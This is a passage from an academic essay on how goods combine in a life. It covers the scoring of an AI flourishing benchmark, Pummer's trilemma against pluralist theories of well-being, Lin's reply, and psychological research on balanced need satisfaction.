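The size of the penalty also depends on where the scale begins. The rubric gives each piece of advice between −103 and 32.5 points. The benchmark raises negative results to zero and rescales the rest to run from 0 to 100, so harmful advice and useless advice both score zero. Suppose the benchmark had instead converted −103 to 0 and 32.5 to 100. If the scores in the example came only from the rubric, and no answer had a negative result, the 90s would become 97.6 and the 30 would become 83.2. The geometric mean would then be 95.4 and the arithmetic mean 95.5, so the penalty for imbalance would almost disappear even though the answers were the same.

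When a part's score is near zero, errors in it have a large effect on the combined score. GPT-4o mini scored 85 and 82 on the two parts of character that concern advice, but only 6 on the factual part, a set of multiple-choice questions about moral scenarios from an older benchmark. Its score for character was therefore 34, where an arithmetic mean would have been 58. Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) acknowledges that models do unusually badly on these questions. Between December 2025 and June 2026, GPT-5.1's accuracy on them fell from 83 per cent to 37. That change alone would lower its overall score from 83 to about 80, and the published score fell to 79.

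Scores from later editions are not directly comparable with those of July 2025. Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* (2025), the December report, uses a revised set of 807 questions, on which o3 scored 84, compared with 72 in July. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) compares the general rubric with a Christian one, using the same 20 models and questions. The average faith score was 79 under the general rubric and 48 under the Christian one. The best general scores in the June 2026 edition, which covers 36 models, were 83 to 84.

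Even with perfect scales, the benchmark would not show how goods combine in a life. Hilliard and colleagues accept that financial stability is not an end in itself, so at least one of the seven dimensions is a means to well-being rather than a component of it. The scores also describe a model's answers, not anyone's life. A person who gets good financial advice but poor advice about friendship from a model can ask someone else about her friends. So even if friendship and financial security are strong complements in her life, that is not a reason to multiply the model's scores.

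## Lopsided lives

Extreme lives are a harder test of a welfare function than ordinary ones. Pummer uses them to argue that pluralists have no plausible way to combine pleasure with other goods.

Pummer starts with a case that favours pluralism, Roger Crisp's version of Robert Nozick's experience machine. Life A contains a lot of pleasure, friendship, knowledge and satisfied desire. Life B feels exactly the same from the inside, but the person spends all of it connected to a computer that simulates life A. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good. Most people think A is better, and a pluralist can easily explain why. Life B is lopsided because it has pleasure and little else. Pummer then turns to lives that are lopsided in the other direction, with a great deal of everything except pleasure.

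### Two constraints

Pummer considers two limits on how good such a life can be. The first, No Pleasure, No Well-Being, is the claim that a life without pleasure cannot be good overall, no matter how much else it contains. Adams and Kagan accept this claim and Sarch rejects it, but Pummer doesn't rely on it.

The second, weaker constraint is Enough Pain, Limited Well-Being. Under this constraint, for some finite amount of pain, the well-being in a life with at least that much pain and no pleasure cannot exceed some finite level, whatever else the life contains. Someone can accept this without naming the level, and can also hold that more knowledge or friendship always makes such a life a little better, so long as its total well-being stays below the limit.

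Hedonism satisfies both constraints, because on that theory the other goods improve a life only through pleasure. Pummer argues that pluralists must reject the second constraint, accept it only for lives below some threshold of pleasure and pain, or limit what the other goods can contribute to any life.

Anyone who rejects the constraint must accept that a life of agony could be better than any life anyone has lived so far. Suppose a woman has 1,000 units of pain and no pleasure. If goods simply add up, a million units of knowledge bring her total to 999,000. If the value of knowledge is instead the square root of its amount, she needs 4 million units to reach a total of 1,000.

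A pluralist could reply that the constraint is less obvious than it sounds, because it also applies to lives in which pain takes up only a small part. Suppose someone suffers terribly for fifty years and then spends a billion years without pain or pleasure, making discoveries and helping her friends. It is not clear that the value of her life must stay below a fixed level. It is also unclear what a billion years of friendship without pleasure would be like, so intuitions about the case deserve little weight on either side.

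### A threshold for pain

The second option is to let the other goods count without limit unless a life contains too much pain. Suppose they count in full in any life with less than 100 units of pain, but can add at most 10 units of well-being to a life with 100 units or more. Life C has 99.99 units of pain and life D has 100, and the two are otherwise identical. If we add a million units of knowledge to both, C improves by a million and D by no more than 10. Adding more knowledge can make the gap as large as we like.

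Pummer calls this hypersensitivity, because an unlimited difference in well-being depends entirely on a very slight difference in the facts. He finds this hard to believe, but admits he has little argument against it. His objection does not apply to small differences that have large effects. If running slightly faster wins someone a race, the victory and everything that follows from it are further differences between the two lives. The extra pain in life D has no such effects.

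Adding a requirement about pleasure doesn't remove the problem. If a life needs both enough pleasure and not too much pain, we can compare a life that just meets both requirements with one that just misses both, and the combined difference between them is still slight.

A pluralist might instead require each good to come with its own pleasure, as when someone enjoys each thing she learns. A tiny difference in total pleasure could still determine whether a million such goods meet the requirement, because each can fall short by as little as we like. Suppose each good requires 1 unit of pleasure, and each of the million pleasures in one life falls short by a billionth of a unit. None of the goods meets the requirement, yet the total shortfall is only a thousandth of a unit.

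Another reply is that the threshold is vague, so no pair of lives lies on either side of it. Pummer answers that this depends on what vagueness is. According to epistemicists, a vague boundary is a sharp one whose location we cannot know. Some pair of lives would still differ enormously because of a tiny amount of pain, even though nobody could identify the pair. According to supervaluationists, a vague claim is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise. Every way of making the threshold precise puts it somewhere, so it is true that some such pair exists, although it is not true of any particular pair that it is the one. The reply works only on some other theory of vagueness, and Pummer leaves that possibility open.

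### Limits on the other goods

The remaining option is to limit the other goods in every life. One version limits how much of them a life can contain. Human lives are clearly limited in this way, but Pummer asks about any possible being. A being that lived long enough could have any amount of knowledge or friendship at an ordinary human pace. Perhaps a being that lived much faster could fit the same amount into a second.

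A pluralist might say that pain limits how much of the other goods a life can contain. Pummer replies that a very long life could have all its pain in the first half and its knowledge in the second. He allows that love and the appreciation of beauty may be different, because they may require some pleasure.

Some goods, such as taking pleasure in beauty, include pleasure by definition, so the amount of pleasure in a life may limit how much of these goods it can contain. Pummer replies that we can separate the pleasure from the rest. In a series of people who are equally aware of a beautiful landscape, each could enjoy it slightly less than the one before, until the last feels nothing. We can then ask what that joyless awareness contributes, and whether enough of it could make a life arbitrarily good.

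Someone who thinks the parts of a composite good are worthless on their own will say that beauty without pleasure contributes nothing. This satisfies both constraints, but she must still say how much the composite is worth when the pleasure is very faint. If its value is the amount of pleasure multiplied by the amount of beauty, even the faintest pleasure allows unlimited value, given enough beauty. If the amount of pleasure limits the value, a vast increase in beauty may add almost nothing.

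A pluralist can also let a life contain any amount of the other goods but limit how much they add to its value. Temkin's capped model applies a similar limit to whole outcomes. The pluralist's limit can be the same for everyone or depend on how much pleasure and pain the life contains. Pummer illustrates the result with four painless lives in which the other goods can add at most 1,000 units of well-being.

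| Life | Pleasure | Other goods | What the other goods add |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 200 | 999 |
| Q | 100 | 5 | 300 |
| V | 100 | 20,000,000 | 999.999 |
| W | 100 | 500 | 999.99 |

Life P has 195 more units of the other goods than life Q, and these add 699 units of well-being. Life V has almost 20 million more units of these goods than life W, but they add only 0.009 units of well-being. Pummer finds this insensitivity to large differences implausible in any limit of this kind.

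The contrast is so extreme partly because Pummer's curve rises very quickly. If g units of the other goods add 1,000g/(g + 1,000) instead, the limit is still 1,000, but P is ahead of Q by 162 and V is ahead of W by 667. Pummer could then make the same point with larger numbers, since going from 20 million units to 20 billion would add only 0.05. Raising the limit would move the problem further from ordinary lives, but it would also let the other goods outweigh more pain. With a limit of 1,000, no life with more than 1,000 units of pain and no pleasure can be good overall, but with a limit of a million, a life with 900,000 units of pain could be.

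Pummer thinks that limits on contribution lead to another kind of hypersensitivity, which depends on what counts as a single life. He doesn't explain the problem in detail, but it presumably works like this. Suppose a being lives so long that if its memories were slightly weaker, it would be a succession of 1,000 people instead of one. If each person's other goods can add up to at most 1,000 units, this change raises the total limit from 1,000 to a million, although almost nothing else has changed.

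### Pain at every moment

Pummer offers a narrower constraint for readers who doubt the second one. It is harder to deny because it covers only lives with no pleasure and at least a certain amount of pain at every moment. He suggests that such a life cannot be better than some finite level, however much else it contains. The example of fifty bad years followed by a billion painless ones is no objection, because the constraint does not cover that life.

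The earlier options lead to the same problems. Suppose the threshold is 10 units of pain per hour, and two people each live for a million hours. One is always at 10 units and the other is always a billionth of a unit below. Their total pain differs by only a thousandth of a unit, but the other goods can add any amount of value to the second life and only a limited amount to the first.

This constraint gives the pluralist a better reason to think that pain limits how much of the other goods a life can contain. A person in constant agony has no painless time to study or make friends, and she could hardly concentrate on anything but the pain. Pummer grants that this is true of people, but argues that other beings might be different. He imagines a life full of pleasure and other goods, then replaces every pleasure with an equally intense pain while leaving everything else unchanged. Philosophers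 of mind discuss a similar case, in which one person sees red wherever another sees green but behaves in the same way.

Whether this exchange is possible depends on what pleasure is. Pummer treats pleasure and pain as distinctive feelings, which makes the exchange easier to accept. Parfit holds that an experience is pleasant because the person wants it while having it. If so, the exchange would also have to change what she wants at every moment, and it could not leave all her other goods unchanged, at least if satisfied desires are among them. Pummer accepts that his case will not persuade people who think such an exchange is impossible.

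### Testing the rules

We can use the trilemma to test the rules from earlier sections. Let p be pleasure minus pain, and g the amount of all other goods. The table shows how high a life's score can rise as g increases, for three painless lives with different amounts of pleasure.

| Rule | Limit when p = 0 | Limit when p = 0.001 | Limit when p = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p + g | None | None | None |
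| √p + √g | None | None | None |
| p + g + ½pg | None | None | None |
| p × g | 0 | None | None |
| p + 1,000g/(g + 1,000) | 1,000 | 1,000.001 | 1,100 |
| 2pg/(p + g) | 0 | 0.002 | 200 |
| min(p, g) | 0 | 0.001 | 100 |

The first three rules break the first constraint. The sum also breaks the second, because a large enough g can raise the total to any level despite any finite amount of pain. So does the third rule if its extra term counts only when both amounts are positive, and so do the square roots if we subtract pain separately. Sarch's preferred rule, which raises one good to a power that depends on the other, also has no limit as long as the power stays above zero.

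The product satisfies the first constraint but is too sensitive to small amounts of a good. A life with no pleasure scores zero whatever else it contains, but adding 0.001 units of pleasure to a life with a billion units of other goods raises its score from zero to a million.

The capped sum satisfies the second constraint but fails the first, because a life without pleasure can still score almost 1,000. It is not hypersensitive, since an extra 0.001 units of pleasure never adds more than 0.001 to the score, but it is insensitive to very large differences in the other goods.

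The formula p + g − k|p − g| penalizes imbalance, but it has different problems depending on the size of k. If k is ½, gains in g always raise the score, so a life of agony can reach any score if g is high enough. If k is 1, further gains in g add nothing once g is larger than p, and if k is more than 1, they make the life worse.

The second-last rule, 2pg/(p + g), is the harmonic mean, which has ρ = −1. For lives where neither amount is negative, the constant-elasticity family divides into the three cases of the trilemma. When ρ is greater than 0, a life without pleasure can reach any score. When ρ is 0, a life without pleasure scores zero, but one with even a trace of pleasure can reach any score. When ρ is below 0, a life's score is limited to a fixed multiple of its amount of pleasure, so a trace of pleasure never makes an enormous difference, but large gains in the other goods eventually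 add very little.

No smoother rule can avoid all three problems. Suppose adding more of the other goods never makes a life worse, and their effect is limited in a life with a certain amount of pain but unlimited in some pleasanter life. We can connect the two lives by a series of tiny steps, each with slightly less pain or slightly more pleasure. At some step the limit must disappear. The lives on either side of that step are almost identical, yet the gap between their scores grows without limit as we add the same goods to both. This happens even if the score changes smoothly at every fixed amount of those goods. We can avoid such a step while keeping the constraint only if the effect of these goods is limited in every life, which brings back the insensitivity to large differences.

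However, a rule can confine the problem to lives that no one will ever lead. Suppose an amount g of the other goods adds g^s, where the power s falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as pain approaches a critical level. Just below that level, s might be 0.001. The other goods could in principle still add any amount, but raising their contribution from 1 to 2 would take about 10^301 units. The trilemma therefore shows that no rule meets all of Pummer's demands for every possible life. Whether this matters depends on how far we trust our intuitions about such large amounts.

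### Lin's defence of pluralism

Lin (2024), in *Pleasure, Pain, and Pluralism about Well-Being*, defends pluralists against this kind of objection. Pummer knew the paper under an earlier title, "Well-Being and Hedonic Indispensability". Lin replies first to a simple version of the objection and then to Pummer's. The simple version has four steps:

1. If a life goes badly enough in terms of pleasure and pain, there is a finite limit to how good it can be. Lin's example is a person who never feels pleasure and spends two years in unrelenting agony.
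2. According to pluralists, something other than pleasure is good for a person in itself.
3. If so, enough of that good could make her life as good as we like, despite the agony.
4. This contradicts the limit, so pluralism is false.

The third step does not follow from the second. Knowledge can be good in itself even if the amount it can add is limited, as in the capped sum, or if its value depends on how much pleasure accompanies it. A pluralist can therefore accept the limit in the first step and reject the third step.

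Pummer's version is harder to answer because he argues for the third step instead of assuming it. He claims that every way of avoiding it leads to either hypersensitivity or insensitivity. A pluralist who accepts the constraint therefore has to show that one of these is less implausible than Pummer thinks.

Pummer called an unpublished version of Lin's reply good, but said he had a response, which depends partly on the problem of what counts as a single life. He raises that problem only against limits on how much the other goods can contribute, which suggests that he and Lin disagree mainly about those limits. A successful defence of the limits would remove the premise that insensitivity to large differences is implausible, but would leave the constraint and the objection to hypersensitivity in place.

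That premise is weakest when the limit depends on pleasure. Lives V and W are both lopsided, since V has 20 million units of other goods but only 100 of pleasure. Under the harmonic mean, going from W to V adds only 33 units of well-being because pleasure is so scarce. If both lives had 20 million units of pleasure, the same change would raise well-being from about 1,000 to 20 million. Someone who thinks that goods complement one another can say that the extra goods would matter enormously if the person could enjoy them, and can expect a vast increase in knowledge to do little for someone who has hardly any pleasure in comparison.

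The harmonic mean also partly avoids the problem of what counts as a single life. A life with 100 units each of pleasure and other goods scores 100, and if we count it as two lives with 50 units of each, they score 50 apiece, for the same total. But if all the pleasure comes in the first half and all the other goods in the second, the two lives score nothing, so the total still depends heavily on whether we count one life or two.

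The harmonic mean also gives absurd results when someone has more pain than pleasure, so that p is negative. The simplest remedy is to let the score equal p in those cases, but then a friend could raise her score only by changing how she feels. Adding a small capped term for the other goods would fix this. It would break the first constraint but not the second.

### Does the argument favour hedonism?

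Pummer compares the debate to a theory of the universe. Intuitions about friendship, knowledge and freedom produce a "big bang" of longer and longer lists of goods. Intuitions about lopsided lives and hypersensitivity may then force theories to become simpler in a "big crunch" until only hedonism is left. He thinks one can reasonably hold that hedonism is less implausible than either accepting hypersensitivity or denying the constraint about pain at every moment, though he does not claim to have proved it.

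But similar constraints apply to other goods. Pummer suggests that a life with enough frustrated desire and no satisfied desire might also have a finite limit on how good it can be, no matter how much pleasure it contains. The same might be true of a life with enough irrationality and no rationality. If arguments like his worked for these constraints, they would support a pure desire theory or a theory on which rationality is the only good. He suspects that these arguments are weaker. Even if he is wrong, he thinks hedonism might still be the best simple theory, because more people agree about pleasure than about any other good, and hedonism is probably the most popular theory of this kind.

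This popularity is weak support. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble acknowledges that hedonism has relatively few advocates today, and attributes this to three influential objections, including the experience machine. Wide agreement that pleasure is good also doesn't favor hedonism over pluralism, because pluralists also think pleasure is good.

The parallel constraints weaken the case for hedonism more than Pummer's discussion suggests, because no simple theory can satisfy all of them. Hedonism satisfies the constraint about pain but breaks the one about frustrated desires, since enough pleasure could make a life of complete frustration as good as we like. A pure desire theory can satisfy the constraint about frustration but breaks the one about pain if a person's desires can be satisfied while she suffers. Someone who accepts both constraints would do better with a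 rule like the harmonic mean, which limits what each good can add when another is scarce. So the argument supports hedonism in particular only if the constraint about pain is much more plausible than the others.

It probably is more plausible, because agony seems bad whatever else is true of a person, whereas someone with frustrated desires who feels wonderful may seem to be doing quite well. But people who think life A is much better than life B may also doubt that any amount of simulated happiness could make up for the loss of everything else. Lin (2021) argues in *Philosopher Spotlight*, an overview of his own work, that the experience machine counts against hedonism because it casts doubt on the claim that two lives can differ in well-being only if they feel different. The trilemma does not rebut that argument.

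People may also find the constraint about pain appealing for a reason that hedonists cannot accept. In *Minimalist views of wellbeing*, Ajantaival (2023) objects that hedonism, like every theory that measures well-being as good minus bad, assumes that goods can offset bads. Suppose two years of agony contain 1,000 units of pain a day, and every later day contains 1 unit of mild pleasure. Hedonism implies that 2,000 years of this pleasure make up for the agony, and that with enough further years the life can become as good as we like. Pummer's constraints don't cover this life, because it contains some pleasure. But anyone who accepts them because she thinks nothing could make up for such agony also has a reason to reject hedonism.

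Pummer also considers whether his argument would give hedonists reason to adopt an even simpler theory. Ordinary hedonists count both the intensity and the duration of a pleasure. It seems plausible that a life with only very faint pleasure at each moment cannot exceed some finite level of goodness, however long it lasts. A hedonist who accepts this faces the same choice between hypersensitivity and an implausible limit. She could avoid that choice by adopting the simpler theory, which counts only intensity, but then one second at an intensity of 1,000 would be better than 10,000 years at 999.99999, which Pummer thinks is plainly false.

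He answers that the intuition that duration matters is much stronger than the intuition that faint pleasures have a limit, so a hedonist can reject the limit. A pluralist can similarly reply that she is more confident that friendship and knowledge matter than that agony limits how good every possible life can be. Pummer thinks that her confidence is misplaced, and that intuitions about agony are more reliable than those about the value of knowledge. The trilemma shows only that some of these intuitions must be rejected, so it doesn't settle the disagreement.

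## What psychology and surveys show

Pummer's argument relies on intuitions about lives nobody will lead, whereas psychologists and economists ask ordinary people how well their lives are going and what they would choose. Much of the research on balance draws on self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. According to this theory, people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy (a sense of acting by choice), competence (a sense of being effective) and relatedness (a sense of connection with others).

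These needs resemble autonomy, achievement and friendship on Hooker's list, but the questionnaires measure feelings. An employee who agrees that she feels part of a group at work gets a high score for relatedness even if her colleagues secretly dislike her.

### Balance among three needs

Kennon Sheldon and Christopher Niemiec (2006), in *It's Not Just the Amount That Counts*, asked whether people are better off when their three needs are about equally satisfied. They ran four studies with students, using single surveys, surveys repeated over time and daily diaries. They measured balance by adding up the gaps in satisfaction between each pair of needs, then reversing the total so that a higher score meant more balance. Students with more balanced needs reported higher well-being, even after Sheldon and Niemiec adjusted for how well each need was satisfied.

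Dysvik, Kuvaas and Gagné (2013) point out in *An investigation of the unique, synergistic, and balanced relationships between basic psychological needs* that balance explained only 1 to 3 per cent of the differences in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.1 to 0.17.

The balance score is also unaffected by the middle need, because the three gaps always add up to twice the distance between the highest need and the lowest. On a scale from 1 to 5, a person with scores of 1, 3 and 5 has gaps of 2, 2 and 4. A person with scores of 1, 1 and 5 has gaps of 0, 4 and 4. Both totals are 8, although the second person has two badly neglected needs and the first has one.

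Several welfare functions could produce Sheldon and Niemiec's result. The table compares three people with the same total on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Needs | Sum of gaps | Plain sum | Sum of square roots | Product | Sum minus a tenth of the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 12 | 6.00 | 64 | 12.0 |
| 3, 3, 6 | 6 | 12 | 5.91 | 54 | 11.4 |
| 1, 4, 7 | 12 | 12 | 5.65 | 28 | 10.8 |

Only the plain sum gives all three people the same score. The other functions all rank them in the same order, but they do so for different reasons. The square roots represent diminishing returns, the product makes the needs complements, and only the last function penalizes unevenness. A positive effect of balance is therefore some evidence against a plain sum, but it doesn't show that evenness is good in itself.

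### Three hypotheses about employees

Dysvik and colleagues tested these ideas against one another with 625 employees of a Norwegian transport company and 629 employees from more than 400 other Norwegian organisations. They measured intrinsic motivation, meaning doing a job because it is interesting and enjoyable. The additive hypothesis says that satisfying each need adds to motivation whatever the level of the others. The synergistic hypothesis says that the needs increase motivation only in combination, and the balance hypothesis says that satisfying the three needs evenly adds to motivation beyond the effect of how well each is satisfied.

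Autonomy and relatedness each predicted motivation when the other needs were held constant. In the transport company, employees one standard deviation higher in autonomy were about 0.27 standard deviations higher in motivation, and the figure for relatedness was 0.19. In the second sample, the figures were 0.30 and 0.28. Competence had no clear effect of its own in either sample.

Dysvik and colleagues then tested whether the effect of one need depended on another. All three pairs of needs interacted in the transport company, but only one of these interactions appeared again in the second sample.

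| Pair of needs | Transport company | Other organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Competence and autonomy | Competence helped only when autonomy was high | The same |
| Relatedness and autonomy | Relatedness helped only when autonomy was high | No interaction |
| Competence and relatedness | Competence helped only when relatedness was low | No interaction |

The first two patterns in the transport company are what we would expect from complements. The third is the reverse, since competence did more for people who lacked good relationships at work. The synergistic hypothesis predicted an interaction among all three needs, but neither sample had one. The result for competence and autonomy is the most convincing, because it appeared in both samples even though the second measured autonomy differently, by how much freedom the job allowed.

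It also fits an earlier experiment by Ryan, which Dysvik and colleagues describe. Praise that only informed people they had done well increased their motivation, but praise that felt controlling reduced it. A person may need to feel responsible for a success before she can enjoy it. But this is a claim about what causes enjoyment, and a hedonist could accept it without thinking that competence is valuable in itself. To show that competence and autonomy are complements in value, we would need to compare lives with equal enjoyment.

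An experiment by Sheldon and Vincent Filak (2008) supports the additive hypothesis instead. They raised or lowered satisfaction of each need separately, giving eight combinations, and found that satisfying each of the three needs increased intrinsic motivation, with no interactions between them. Because they manipulated the needs, their result is better evidence about causes than a one-time survey, where motivation may also affect how competent people feel. Dysvik and colleagues suggest that competence may have helped in such experiments because the tasks were already interesting.

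Dysvik and colleagues also mention a possible fault in their measure of competence. It records whether people have mastered their work, but the enjoyment may come from the process of mastering it. An employee who learned everything about her job years ago could score highly and still be bored.

### Problems with the balance score

In both Norwegian samples, employees with more balanced needs had slightly higher motivation, with correlations of 0.15 and 0.17. The questionnaire's 1-to-5 scale may explain part of this, because people with very high average scores automatically tend to have high balance scores too. Someone who averages 5 must have scored 5 on every need, while someone who averages 3 could have scores of 1, 3 and 5.

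When Dysvik and colleagues controlled for the levels of the needs and their interactions, balance had no additional effect in the transport company, and its effect became negative in the second sample. They regard this reversal as a statistical artefact that prevents an adequate test, and suggest that balance might still matter for well-being, even if it does not matter for motivation or at work.

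Gillet, Morin and colleagues (2020), in *The Forest and the Trees*, criticise the use of difference scores to measure balance. These scores are very sensitive to measurement error, because errors in both ratings affect the gap between them. Gillet and colleagues also argue that the balance score is mathematically redundant once an equation includes interactions among the needs, which could explain why it added so little. The redundancy cannot be complete, because Dysvik and colleagues were able to estimate a separate effect of balance, and they found one in the second sample. But the overlap makes any such estimate hard to interpret.

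Response surface analysis avoids the difference score by estimating how the outcome varies with the needs themselves. For two needs, with scores x and y measured from their averages, the equation is

outcome = b₀ + b₁x + b₂y + b₃x² + b₄xy + b₅y².

If b₃ and b₅ are negative and b₄ is zero, each need has diminishing returns and the two do not interact. If b₄ is positive and the other two are zero, the needs behave as complements. Subtracting a penalty for unevenness of k(x − y)², which expands to kx² − 2kxy + ky², would make b₃ and b₅ equal to −k and b₄ equal to 2k. A researcher could use this pattern to tell a penalty from diminishing returns or complementarity alone, although the three can also occur together.

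Such a test is difficult because people who have one need well satisfied tend to have the others satisfied too. Few people therefore have a very high x and a very low y, and they are the ones needed to detect a penalty. The coefficients also depend on the scale of the outcome, so changing the scale could create or remove an interaction.

Gillet and colleagues use a different method, which separates a person's general level of need satisfaction from how far satisfaction of each need departs from that level. They found that this method fitted questionnaire answers from 523 French workers better than treating the needs as three separate quantities. They describe the departures as a direct measure of imbalance.

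This measure does not test whether balance is good, at least when researchers look only for a straight-line relationship. Suppose two employees have the same general level, but one feels more competent than that level predicts and the other feels less competent. If balance matters, both departures should be harmful, and a straight line cannot show that. Gillet and colleagues report that in an earlier study by Sánchez-Oliva and colleagues (2017), people who felt more competent than their general level predicted were less detached from their work and felt more effective. This suggests that competence matters in its own right, and gives no sign that satisfying the need for competence more than the other needs is a problem.

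### Work and personal life

Needs can also be satisfied unevenly across areas of life. Fernet, Morin and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological need satisfaction across work and personal life*, call the evidence for balance equivocal. They cite Milyavskaya and colleagues (2009), who found lower well-being among adolescents whose needs were unevenly satisfied across school, home, friendships and jobs.

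Fernet and colleagues surveyed 1,024 employees and sorted them into five groups by their pattern of need satisfaction. One group was satisfied both at work and in personal life, one was satisfied in neither, and the other three were much more satisfied in one area than in the other. The group satisfied in both areas did much better than the group satisfied in neither, with more vitality, less distress and less absence from work. But two of the three uneven groups also did very well.

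This suggests that a good personal life can partly make up for a poor job, or the reverse. It does not show that one component of a good life can replace another, because people can find the same goods at work and in their personal lives. Someone with close friends at work and few outside it may have as much friendship as someone whose friends all live on her street. Even someone who thinks that friendship and achievement are strict complements could expect both of these people to do well.

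### Whether the needs are necessary

Researchers can also use necessary condition analysis to check whether anyone does well with a particular need unmet. They plot each person's satisfaction of that need against an outcome such as vigour and look for an empty corner where people with low satisfaction but a very good outcome would be. They then measure how much of the graph is empty. The method looks promising as a test of whether goods can replace one another, because if well-being depended on the scarcest good, nobody with any need poorly met could do well.

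Ding and Kuvaas (2025), in *Are Basic Psychological Needs Necessary?*, applied the method to 550 people in Germany and 417 in the United Kingdom and the United States. Their results generally supported the claim that need satisfaction at work is necessary for intrinsic motivation, life satisfaction and vigour. The limits were strongest for motivation and vigour. Olafsen and Marescaux (2026) tested the satisfaction and frustration of the needs in three samples of employees, one of which they followed over time. Their results varied across samples and outcomes.

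An empty corner does not rule out a plain sum, because every questionnaire has a highest possible answer. Suppose three needs each run from 0 to 10 and well-being is their sum. A person who scores 0 on one need can reach a well-being of at most 20 out of 30, even with 10 on the other two. This leaves the corner of the graph for low need and high well-being empty, even though the needs are perfect substitutes. One sixth of the graph is empty in this case, and half would be empty if well-being were the minimum of the three.

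The size of the empty area is therefore more informative than its existence. Even so, people who avoid high ratings on questionnaires will report both low need satisfaction and low vigour, which can leave the same corner empty.

### Needs in 123 countries

In *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), Louis Tay and Ed Diener used Gallup World Poll data from more than 60,000 people in 123 countries. They looked at whether people had enough food and shelter, felt safe, had others to rely on, felt respected, used their skills and chose how to spend their time. Meeting each of these needs was associated with well-being, largely regardless of whether the others were met.

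This is some of the best evidence that goods make separate contributions in ordinary lives. If people's evaluations of their lives followed the minimum rule, friendship would make no difference to someone who was hungry. Tay and Diener's result suggests that it does, and that people can benefit from company or respect before they have secured food and safety. But Tay and Diener compared different people at one time, so happier people may make friends more easily, or notice more often that others respect them.

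Which needs mattered most depended on which outcome was measured. People's overall evaluations of their lives were most closely related to basic needs such as food and shelter, while their positive feelings were most closely related to social needs and respect. *Wealth and happiness across the world* (Diener, 2010) reports a similar contrast for income, which predicted life evaluation moderately well but feelings much less well. A hedonist and a life-satisfaction theorist could therefore draw different conclusions from the same survey about which goods deserve the most weight.

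Researchers often choose life satisfaction as the outcome. Mitchell and Alexandrova attribute its popularity largely to convenience, because a single question fits easily into a large survey and produces comparable numbers. Its defenders also value that it lets people judge their lives by their own standards. Critics doubt that people can combine so much information about their lives into one answer, and suspect that the answers partly reflect culture.

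Life-satisfaction theorists take these answers as direct evidence about well-being, but objective-list theorists see satisfaction as at most one component of a good life or an imperfect guide to the others. On their view, a person who gains a second close friend may be much better off even if her satisfaction hardly rises.

Results for a whole population can also hide how each person combines goods. Suppose half the people in a survey care only about friendship and the other half only about achievement. Average satisfaction rises equally with either good, so the two look like perfect substitutes, although neither half would accept the other's good in place of its own.

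### Ratings on a fixed scale

A survey scale with a highest answer can make a good appear to have diminishing returns when it has none. Diener reports that life evaluations rise in a straight line with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income goes with about the same improvement. An extra thousand dollars then goes with a smaller improvement for a rich person than for a poor one. This may be because extra money buys less that matters to the rich, or because people near the top of the scale have little room to report further improvement.

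The same problem affects interactions. Suppose a person's well-being is 5 with neither of two goods, 8 with either one and 11 with both, so that each good adds 3 whether or not the person has the other. If the questionnaire's scale stops at 10, the second good appears to add only 2, and the goods look as if they reduce each other's value. The same limit could hide the fact that two goods are complements.

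The lower limit of a scale can have the opposite effect. If well-being is −4 with neither good, −1 with one and 2 with both, a questionnaire that starts at 0 records 0, 0 and 2. The goods look like complements, although each adds 3 to actual well-being. In the Norwegian samples, competence helped only when autonomy was high. A lower limit could explain that result, but an upper limit cannot, because it would have made the pattern harder to find.

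### Pleasure, engagement and meaning

Christopher Peterson, Nansook Park and Martin Seligman (2005), in *Orientations to Happiness and Life Satisfaction*, asked 845 adults online how far they pursued happiness through pleasure, engagement (absorption in what one is doing) and meaning. Each of the three predicted life satisfaction, and people low on all of them reported especially low satisfaction. Peterson and colleagues contrasted this "empty life" with a "full life" that contains all three.

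This could equally suggest that the three goods complete one another or that they replace one another. Suppose satisfaction is 4 for people who pursue none of them, 6 for those who pursue one, 6.5 for two and 7 for all three. The empty life is then especially bad, yet each good adds less when another is already present. If the goods were complements, the second and third would add more than the first, and the full life would stand out instead.

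The questionnaire also measured how people pursue happiness rather than how much pleasure or meaning they had, and someone can devote herself to seeking meaning without finding any.

The Global Flourishing Study could provide a better test. It follows more than 200,000 people in 22 countries over several years, asking about happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Its usual overall score is a simple average, which treats the six areas as perfect substitutes. But researchers could use the individual answers to test, for example, whether people gain more happiness from a new friendship when their health is good. Comparing each person's answers over time would also reduce the distortion from people who rate everything highly.

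### How much people want

Desire theorists hold that what people want is directly relevant to what is good for them. On other theories it is at most indirect evidence, since people may want the wrong things or want some things for other people's sake.

Matthew Hornsey and colleagues (2018), in *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?*, asked 2,392 people in one study and 6,239 in a second to choose their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health, self-esteem, intelligence and length of life. Many chose less than the maximum even when nothing prevented them from having it, which we would not expect if more of a good thing were always better. People in cultures that emphasise change, context and contradiction, such as China and Japan, chose lower levels for themselves than people elsewhere did, but not for society.

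The answers about intelligence and lifespan are the easiest to interpret because they do not depend on what someone means by 75 out of 100. The typical ideal IQ was about 130, which is high but well short of genius. People typically wanted to live to 90, or to 120 when Hornsey and colleagues asked them to imagine a pill that would keep them young.

That increase suggests that many people chose 90 partly because they were thinking of illness and frailty in old age. It does not explain why they stopped at 120. They may have thought that further years would add nothing, or they may have imagined outliving their friends or growing bored, even though they were asked to assume a perfect world.

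Even if people sincerely want no more than a certain amount of something, we can infer little from this about how they should divide their effort before they reach it. As the threshold curve illustrated, an ideal amount shows where a person would stop, but not whether each unit before that point adds less value than the last.

### What people would give up

Choices between lives provide more direct evidence about how people trade one good for another. Matthew Adler, Paul Dolan and Georgios Kavetsos (2017), in *Would You Choose to Be Happy?*, asked nearly 13,000 people in the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between a life high in happiness but low in another good, such as income, health, family, career success or education, and a life low in happiness but high in that other good. Most people chose the happier life, but many preferred health to happiness.

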